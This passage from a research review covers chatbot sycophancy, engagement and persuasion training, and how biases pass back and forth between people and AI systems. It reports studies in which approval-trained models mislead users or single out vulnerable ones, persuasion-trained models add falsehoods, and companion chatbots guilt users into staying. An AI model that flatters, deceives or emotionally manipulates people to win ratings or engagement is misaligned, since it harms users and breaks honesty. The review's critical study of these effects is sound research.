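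No real people took part in the study, and the researchers concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, especially the setting in which users try something harmful and then rate the conversation. They argue that their result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. That seems plausible, since people like hearing that they are right, often judge a reply before its consequences appear, and can't see whether a booking tool has failed. The researchers also cite a separate study with human evaluators, in which training on approval taught models to mislead people about whether answers were correct.

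This reply is persuasive that the incentive exists, but less persuasive about how strong it is in commercial products. The simulated users came with descriptions that made them easy to tell apart, although the result held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. Real chats may contain fainter clues, or far more of them if a chatbot remembers months of conversation. OpenAI also combines users' ratings with rewards for correctness and safety, which should discourage the worst replies. The GPT-4o episode shows that this combination can fail, but that model flattered users in general rather than learning to single out vulnerable ones.

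A chatbot trained on its users' ratings may learn to tailor its answers to please each user, because users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversations they rate. Training on paid raters' choices mostly avoids this risk. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average.

### Winning over an audience

A model can also learn from the approval of people other than its user, such as shoppers reading a sales pitch it wrote for a seller. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two open models of about 8 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama. Each model wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. It wrote two versions at a time, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between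 them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In the method shown below, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material. The table shows how often each trained model beat its original version with the simulated readers, and how many messages GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product in the sales task or as disinformation in the other two.

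| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The falsehoods were often small. A trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

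The paper's best-known figure is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both numbers come from the Qwen model's social media posts. The 7.5% gain means that the model won 57.5% of contests instead of the 50% expected by chance. The number of posts flagged as disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 to about 49 across 1,024 test articles. The paper also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. However, the two numbers in each of these pairs come from different training methods, and those in the second pair also come from different models.

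The link between winning and deceiving is weaker than the title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches won hardly any more contests after training and became slightly less accurate, with about four more inaccurate pitches in 1,024. Llama's social media posts won more often and became more accurate. Some of the added errors might come from further training of any kind, since the comparison is with the untrained models. Training a copy on randomly chosen messages would test this.

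The gain in persuasion, at least, also held for human participants. They preferred the Llama model's sales pitches from after training to those from before in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost the same rate as the simulated shoppers.

### Chatbots that delay goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many earn money from subscriptions or ads, which gives them a clear reason to prolong conversations. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how chatbots on six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app and sorted the chatbots' replies by hand.

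| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. Flourish, which focuses on well-being, is run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included hinting at something they would miss, claiming that the chatbot would suffer without them, and role-playing physical restraint.

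These figures don't show that training on engagement taught the chatbots to behave this way. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had published its method for lengthening conversations two years earlier. Many chatbots on these apps play fictional characters, and characters in fiction often beg each other to stay. A developer could also have instructed a chatbot to be clingy.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

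| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell her | 98 | 3.60 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. The message that produced it kept people for about 80 seconds longer. Part of the difference may reflect ordinary conversation, since "one more thing" invites a question and a neutral farewell leaves nothing to answer. The researchers had also told participants to say goodbye, so the participants may have been in less of a hurry than someone who wanted to leave.

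Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to write more in response to all five messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. About three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. A chatbot trained to maximise messages after a goodbye might therefore learn tactics that training on ratings or long-term retention would discourage.

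Companies can also design apps to prolong use. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, describes 37 potentially manipulative design patterns in five groups. Its examples include ending replies with teasers for further information and rewarding people for opening Replika every day. One ChatGPT pop-up suggests taking a break but makes the button for continuing much more prominent than the one for leaving.

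Some of the patterns involve looks or self-image. Joshi and colleagues note that certain companion apps give their chatbots glamorous, highly sexualised bodies by default, which could encourage users to stay longer or spend more. Chatbots may also influence people's decisions by making them feel bad about themselves. The report lists risks but does not measure how common they are. Joshi and colleagues started from patterns known in other technologies and asked how these might apply to chatbots, and for some they found no example in current products. They also point out that training can produce manipulative replies that nobody designed.

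### Flattery about rank, talent and looks

Training a chatbot on users' approval could easily produce flattery that encourages them to compare themselves with others. When someone shares an essay, the chatbot can call it clear and well argued, or say that it is better than most people could write. It can do the same with a salary or a selfie.

The users who care most about their position would have the strongest reason to reward such comparisons. In the formula *u* = *x* + *b*(*x* − *m*), convincing a woman that other people have 10 less than she thought raises her utility by 10*b*, which is 2 if her *b* is 0.2 and 5 if it is 0.5. If people are more likely to press thumbs-up when a reply pleases them more, the ratings will over-represent users with a high *b*. Most of these compliments would also be false. If a chatbot's users were typical of the population and it told all of them they were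 in the top tenth, it would be wrong about nine in ten.

Training a chatbot on users' ratings might encourage different kinds of social comparison than training it for longer conversations. Few people would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that told them their friends were better-looking. But someone who feels unattractive may keep asking for reassurance, so training for length could favour replies that leave them slightly unsure. This is conjecture, as is the idea that training on approval increases comparison at all.

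None of the experiments above measured it. Williams and colleagues studied harmful advice, deception and political agreement, El and Zou studied claims about products, candidates and news, and De Freitas and colleagues studied goodbyes. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists seven datasets and studies for evaluating sycophancy, including GlazeBench, which covers flattery specifically, but warns that significant gaps remain in understanding sycophancy's causes and effects. A test that counts only how much a model praises people would miss the relevant difference between praise such as "well argued" and praise about rank, such as "better than your classmates' essays".

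Researchers could first test whether people reward comparisons with others by asking them to rate pairs of equally warm replies, only one of which mentions other people. The raters should judge replies to their own essays or photographs, and do so privately, since people seem reluctant to admit that they care about status. If the raters prefer the comparisons, researchers could use Williams and colleagues' method to measure how much more often a chatbot makes them after repeated training.

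Researchers would need to break the results down by user. If only a few people enjoy hearing that they outrank others, a model could learn to say this only to them, and a test that used typical requests would show nothing unusual.

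## How do chatbots change their users' judgement, self-image and values?

A chatbot that has learned to please its users might change how they judge their own conduct, themselves and other people. To test this, researchers usually assign participants at random to a chatbot instructed to agree with them or to one instructed to stay neutral or disagree, then compare the groups. If the second chatbot disagrees, a difference between the groups doesn't show which group changed.

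### Who was in the wrong?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, side with people who ask for advice. The measure was the share of replies that endorsed what the person had done or planned to do, out of all replies that took a clear position on it.

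On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second set of requests was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The third set described harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

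The paper's best-known figure is that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do. That is about the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the first set, more than twice the human rate. The forum posts probably exaggerate the gap. The researchers set the human rate at zero by selecting posts that the majority had condemned, but some readers may have sided with the writer. The typical model also took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests.

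Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who got endorsement differed from people who got criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

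| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant actions such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. In messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed source significantly changed these effects. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore offer little protection.

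The experiments had no neutral group because, when the researchers tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval. The gap of 1.04 points in the last experiment could therefore mean that endorsement made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. The researchers also didn't know who was at fault in these real quarrels, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

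Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They created it by having a second model remove validating language from the first model's replies. After a single conversation, the 1,099 participants did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, if they had talked to a sycophantic chatbot rather than the neutral one. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the criticism.

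### Why a company might keep the harmful version

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the quality of the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they also said they were 13% more likely to return to the chatbot with similar questions. A company that compares two versions of its chatbot by ratings or return visits would therefore tend to pick the one that leaves people less willing to apologise.

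As with the GPT-4o update, users' approval would hide the harm. Each user sees only one reply and can't know what they would have done after a franker one. Many participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". Part of the harm falls on people who don't rate the chatbot, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

Flattery seems to increase users' approval of a chatbot only up to a point. In Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Participants were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less. But they did not rate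 either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

The ordinary model was already very agreeable. On three sets of test questions with two possible answers, its answer matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for a neutral model. So a company may lose approval by making such a model franker, but gain nothing by making it more flattering. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. If the problem was tone, a company could make a model franker without losing approval.

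People also differ in which kind of chatbot they like. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 participants try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, then choose one to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

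### Feeling better than average

People often form their self-image by comparing themselves with others, for example in intelligence or kindness. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to see themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy.

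*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments on political conversations with chatbots, with 3,285 participants in total. In the first, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that had no special instructions, some with one that validated their view, and some with one that questioned it, while a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third added Claude and Gemini, and distinguished chatbots that supplied facts from ones that only agreed or disagreed.

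Sycophantic chatbots also made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. The third experiment suggests that one-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation made people enjoy the chatbots more. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so those whose views hardened may not have suspected the chatbot's influence.

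A woman who cares how she compares with others will feel better off if she comes to believe she is cleverer than most people, whereas a social media feed full of other people's successes might make her feel worse off. The belief could still do harm, for instance if she rejects useful criticism or applies for jobs she can't get.

The effect on self-image may not last, or may depend on whom people compare themselves with. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person than people with a neutral one did. The standardised difference was 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.1 implied by the p-value, so the trial is evidence against a large effect but not a small one. When participants compared themselves with particular people in their lives, the difference was 0.11 and nearly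 significant. This second comparison deserves a larger test, because it matters more if Frank is right that people care most about their local rank.

The same researchers studied "esteem support", which means validating someone and recognising their strengths. In one survey, people said they wanted this much more from friends and family than from AI. In a separate experiment, a sycophantic chatbot provided considerably more of it than a neutral one (a standardised difference of 0.73). But if someone wants other people to think well of them, a chatbot's praise may be a poor substitute, because no other person hears it.

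### More confident, no closer to the truth

A chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false, by choosing examples that fit what they already think. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got another sequence from GPT-5.1.

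Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that rise by two. If the chatbot answers with 8-10-12, their guess seems much more likely to be right. If the numbers go up to 100, only 48 sequences fit the narrow rule, while 125,000 fit the true one. If the chatbot had drawn 8-10-12 at random from the sequences that obey the rule, it would favour the narrow rule by about 2,600 to 1. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fits the guess, the sequence is no evidence for either rule over the other.

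Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let *h* be a possible rule, *d*₀ the first evidence, and *d*₁ an example that the chatbot draws to fit whatever rule the person has guessed. If people's guesses follow the probabilities that the first evidence supports, and they treat *d*₁ as independent evidence, then

E[P(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = P(*h* | *d*₀)

The left side is the average belief in a rule after the chatbot's example, and the right side is the belief before it. So a large group of such people makes no progress on average, while each person who keeps getting examples that fit one guess becomes surer of it. This happens even to a perfectly rational person if she doesn't know how the chatbot chooses its examples.

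The experiment had 557 participants. The table shows four of its five conditions.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

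The ordinary chatbot helped people about as little as the one told to confirm their guesses. People shown random sequences found the rule five times as often, and those who didn't find it usually came to doubt their wrong guess. The smaller differences are less certain. Confirming and contradicting sequences did not differ significantly in how often people found the rule, and the ordinary chatbot's disadvantage against the contradicting one was barely significant on a one-sided test.

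In the fifth condition, the chatbot was told to make people feel intelligent and correct, but could choose any sequence. 11.8% of people found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that selective facts change beliefs, while praise makes people enjoy the conversation.

Results from a number puzzle may not apply to political convictions or beliefs about oneself, and Naveed and Fain found much less change in their policy discussions. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between chatbot versions. Average confidence rose by similar amounts with all four versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, but the overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. With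 only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

Their second study measured performance. The 198 participants drafted two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them using the chatbot's feedback. The accuracy-first version led people to add about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. The emails may have been too easy for frank criticism to help.

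In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of economic and social decision, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, according to an abstract quoted by the website Human Progress. Most experts had predicted the opposite. The AI was still sycophantic, in that it flattered people and gave them more arguments for their own side. Perhaps people who have thought only about their own side learn more from a few opposing arguments than from many familiar ones. If so, a mildly biased adviser can still be better than none, and the harm depends on how much a chatbot leaves out.

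### What happens over several weeks

Most of these experiments lasted one conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a longer one, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each participant got a text version, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

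An early version of the paper reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users who spent the same amount of time on it. Adjusting for time can mislead here, because the voices led people to talk for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 by text. Matching people on time therefore compares fairly keen text users with average voice users. A revised version reported no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

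In the trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started out. But nobody assigned these people to heavy use. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier in the fourth, and adjusting for loneliness at the start can't correct for that. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the average participant gained or lost from using one.

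In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where encouragement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to take personal problems to it than those who used the neutral one, and by the end were nearly as likely to turn to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). But they spent no less time with other people, felt no less understood by them, and showed no change in intellectual humility.

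Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard against which people judge their friends. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and participants with a smaller gap were less satisfied with their social lives. Similarly, in the hiring experiment, real applicants looked worse beside very attractive AI-generated faces. This explanation is less certain than the drop in satisfaction itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not how understood participants felt. A disappointing week with friends could both narrow the gap and lower satisfaction.

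Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied chatbots that encourage users to form a relationship with them by being warm, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the user. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to this behaviour, and added or subtracted it to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

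The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

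So people came to like the friendly versions less while growing more attached to them. After a month, these versions had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who talked about emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The politics group seemed to improve, so the emotional conversations may have displaced something more useful instead of doing direct harm.

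The greater intention to seek AI companionship is a preference shift, and it is better documented than most of those attributed to recommender systems. Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so the shift can't be explained by people who already wanted companionship choosing the friendlier one. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. The researchers measured stated intentions, not whether people went on to use companion apps.

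Moderately friendly versions were the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the friendliest put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little below the most engaging level of friendliness. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimated that the friendly versions led one extra person in every 23 to show this pattern. Addiction researchers worry about this pattern, but it doesn't mean these participants were addicted.

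These results suggest that a company's incentive to make its chatbot flatter users depends on what the company measures. If it tracked users' satisfaction over a month, it would see much of a friendly chatbot's advantage disappear, but it might not see this if it counted return visits, because people can go back to something they enjoy less and less.

### Opinions and values

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could shift people's views by appealing to their values. The 336 American participants rated their support for defence spending on a scale of 1 to 8, discussed it with a chatbot and rated it again. One chatbot argued for lower spending, one argued for higher spending, and one had instructions to stay neutral.

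Average support fell by 0.44 points after people talked to the chatbot arguing for cuts, rose by 0.18 after the one arguing for more spending, and fell by 0.25 after the neutral one. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one arguing for more spending clearly raised support, by 0.43 points, while the one arguing for cuts made no significant difference.

Wise and colleagues attribute the changes to framing alone, because all the chatbots were supposed to give the same accurate facts. But the two partisan chatbots also had instructions to persuade the user, and both appealed to fiscal conservatism. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can move people towards a policy by arguing for it, but provides little evidence about which values are most persuasive to appeal to. It also doesn't show that anyone's values changed, since people can change their minds about a budget without changing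 what they care about.

The researchers also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from a chatbot's position when it clashes with their politics. Twelve of the 35 conservatives who heard the case for cuts ended up wanting more spending. But so did nine of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be chance. Among liberals who heard the case for more spending, 37% moved towards it and only 11% moved away. The paper's claim that more than half of liberals resisted counts those who didn't change their rating as resisting.

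Outside an experiment, people can choose which chatbot to listen to. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people talked to assistants with various opinions and personalities. Participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching the assistant's personality to the participant's had little or no effect, though introverts rated introverted assistants as less trustworthy and competent.

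If people pick assistants that agree with them, chatbots may entrench existing values more often than they replace them. Someone who already thinks a big house is the mark of success would prefer an assistant that agrees, and would find its arguments more convincing. This is an extrapolation, because the participants rated how persuasive the assistants seemed, which may differ from how much the assistants persuaded them.

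### Advice about looks, dieting and status

None of these experiments measured how a chatbot's advice affects people's feelings about their looks, their eating or their concern with status. It could affect them, because people sometimes act on what chatbots advise. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people were more inclined to act on a sycophantic chatbot's advice than on a neutral one's. But *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

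A chatbot can be sycophantic about users' looks without complimenting them, by accepting their assumptions about what needs to change. Naveed and Fain measured how often their chatbots accepted the assumptions in a user's message without questioning them. The ordinary version did so in about 50% of replies, and the accuracy-first version in 20%. Someone who asks which operation would fix her nose is assuming that it needs fixing, and a chatbot that only compares operations accepts that assumption. Someone who is already thin and asks for a faster way to lose weight may likewise be assuming that they need to lose it. The test messages covered advice and opinions in general, so applying the result to appearance is conjecture.

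Praise from a chatbot could have two opposing effects. A man who sends a chatbot a selfie and hears that he is better-looking than most may feel more satisfied with his looks. He may also come to care more about how he ranks (a higher *b*), which would hurt him whenever he met someone better-looking.

An experiment could separate the two. Adults would send a chatbot a photograph of themselves each week for a month, and researchers would randomly assign them to three groups. In the first, the chatbot would compare their looks favourably with other people's. In the second, it would be equally warm but mention nobody else. In the third, it would discuss something unrelated. Before and after the month, participants would rate their satisfaction with their looks and choose between being attractive among more attractive friends and being plainer but the best-looking of the group. If only the first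 group became more likely to choose being the best-looking, the comparisons would have raised *b*.

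## Do biases grow when people and AI systems learn from each other?

An AI system that changes its users can also change its successors, because developers train new models partly on what people write, post and approve of. Suppose people produce slightly biased data, and a model learns the bias and exaggerates it. People who use the model pick up some of the exaggerated bias. Developers then train the next model partly on what these people write, photograph and rate, and partly on the old model's output. Pedreschi (2025) calls this mutual influence "human-AI coevolution" and considers it understudied.

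A small model shows when the bias grows. Let *B* be the size of the bias, *a* the factor by which the AI multiplies it, and *s* the share of the distance towards the AI's version that people move. After one round,

new bias = *B* + *s*(*aB* − *B*) = *B* × (1 + *s*(*a* − 1))

If *a* = 1.3 and *s* = 0.2, the bias grows by 6% a round and is 1.79 times as large after ten rounds. But people also learn from other evidence, such as the real faces they see every day. If this evidence removes more than about 5.7% of the bias each round, the bias shrinks. If it removes 10%, the bias shrinks by more than a third in ten rounds. Each round probably takes months, because a new model has to be released and people have to get used to it, so people have plenty of time to learn from other evidence.

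### From people to a network and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured both *a* and *s* in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people called 53.1% of them sad. They then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it called 65.3% of new sets sad. The bias grew from about 3 percentage points to 15, so *a* was about 5.

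The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy, with only 63% of them correct. When the researchers used the correct answers and switched enough of them to create a 3-point bias, the network's bias was also 3 points. When they used random answers, 53% of which were "sad", the network classified every set as sad, because the answers were unrelated to the sets and the best guess was always the more common answer. So *a* may be large for judgements on which people disagree a lot, such as who looks successful. A language model that samples its answers would exaggerate less. If it learned exactly that 53% of answers were "sad", it would answer "sad" 53% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 56% of the time at 0.5.

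Another 50 people then judged new sets, seeing the network's answer only after giving their own. Before they had seen any of its answers, they called 49.9% of sets sad. Once they began seeing them, their own first answers averaged 56.3% sad over six blocks, rising to 61.4% in the last. Their rate of sad answers had moved about 40% of the way towards the network's on average, and about 75% by the last block.

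Glickman and Sharot repeated this with answers from other people in place of the network's, and also with false labels.

| Whose answers people saw | How the researchers labelled them | Rise in "sad" answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The network's | AI | 6.4 |
| The network's | Human | 3.9 |
| Other people's | AI | 2.5 |
| Other people's | Human | 0.9 (not significant) |

People seem to learn more from answers they believe come from an AI. They changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with another person. However, the human partners were much less biased than the network (54.8% "sad"), so there was less bias to pick up. The experiment doesn't show how much people would learn from a person as biased as the network.

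The original bias also faded without any AI, falling in the first group from 6.7 points in the first quarter of the task to 1.9 in the rest. The network therefore learned partly from a mistake that people were already correcting, and other people then picked it up from the network.

A second experiment estimated only *s*, because the researchers had programmed the bias into the algorithm. The 120 participants judged what percentage of moving dots went to the right, with help from an algorithm that overstated the percentage by 25 points. Their judgements moved about 8% of the way towards the algorithm's, and those of people in a longer follow-up moved about 20%, the figure used in the example above. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so an AI can also provide evidence that reduces a bias. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them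 more than the biased one, though the effects were equally large.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for photographs of a financial manager. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing such images for 1.5 seconds at a time. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after, which closed 11% of the gap between their initial choices and the images. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns barely changed. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected, since they knew that the images showed financial managers. The experiment also can't be used to estimate *a*, because the researchers compared the images with employment statistics rather than with the pictures Stable Diffusion had learned from.

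None of these experiments tested whether the changes lasted. Glickman and Sharot also did not train a new network on the answers of people who had worked with the first one. They measured how a bias passes from people to a network and from a network to people, but not whether it keeps growing.

A faster feedback loop might form within one long conversation, without any retraining. Dohnány argues that a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases can reinforce each other and deepen a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs. This is a proposed framework rather than a measured result.

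### Does everyone end up writing alike?

The process that spreads a bias can also make people more alike. Suppose two people rate an idea at 30 and 70 out of 100, and both move 20% of the way towards an AI that rates it at 60. Their ratings become 36 and 68, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 to 32. A sycophantic chatbot that agreed with each of them would not have this effect.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which help from AI changed the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing and made their creations more alike. It also cites an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the topic they were writing about. The shift in opinion matters more for the feedback loop between people and AI, because people who have changed their minds may keep writing differently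 without the assistant.

The evidence from the web as a whole is mixed. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found that AI-written websites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other websites were, but found no significant loss of variety in style. AI-written sites also scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. If cheerful pages about careers and holidays make other people's lives look better than they are, they would raise *m* in the formula for comparison-based preferences, though nobody has tested this. The differences may also arise because people use AI mostly for certain kinds of page, such as advertising, that would be cheerful and repetitive whoever wrote them.

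Studies of vocabulary disagree too. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier research, reports that nearly all studies found a less varied vocabulary in AI text than in human text. *SlopBench* (2026) found the opposite for every model and kind of writing it tested. In emails, where the lengths were most comparable, the models scored between 107 and 150 on a measure of variety and people scored 101.5. Newer models may have larger vocabularies. But even if each text uses a varied vocabulary, many texts can still make the same point.

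It is harder to show that people have adopted the words that language models favour. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, counted words such as "delve" and "tapestry" on English web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in 2026. But the count includes AI-written pages. If a third of the pages are AI-written and people's habits haven't changed, these words would only need to be about four and a half times as common on AI-written pages as on human-written ones to explain the whole rise. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, phrases from chatbots and predictive text increasingly turn up in conversation, but its examples include "sounds good", which people said long before chatbots. A better test would track the same people's speech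 or handwritten text over time.

### How much AI output is there to learn from?

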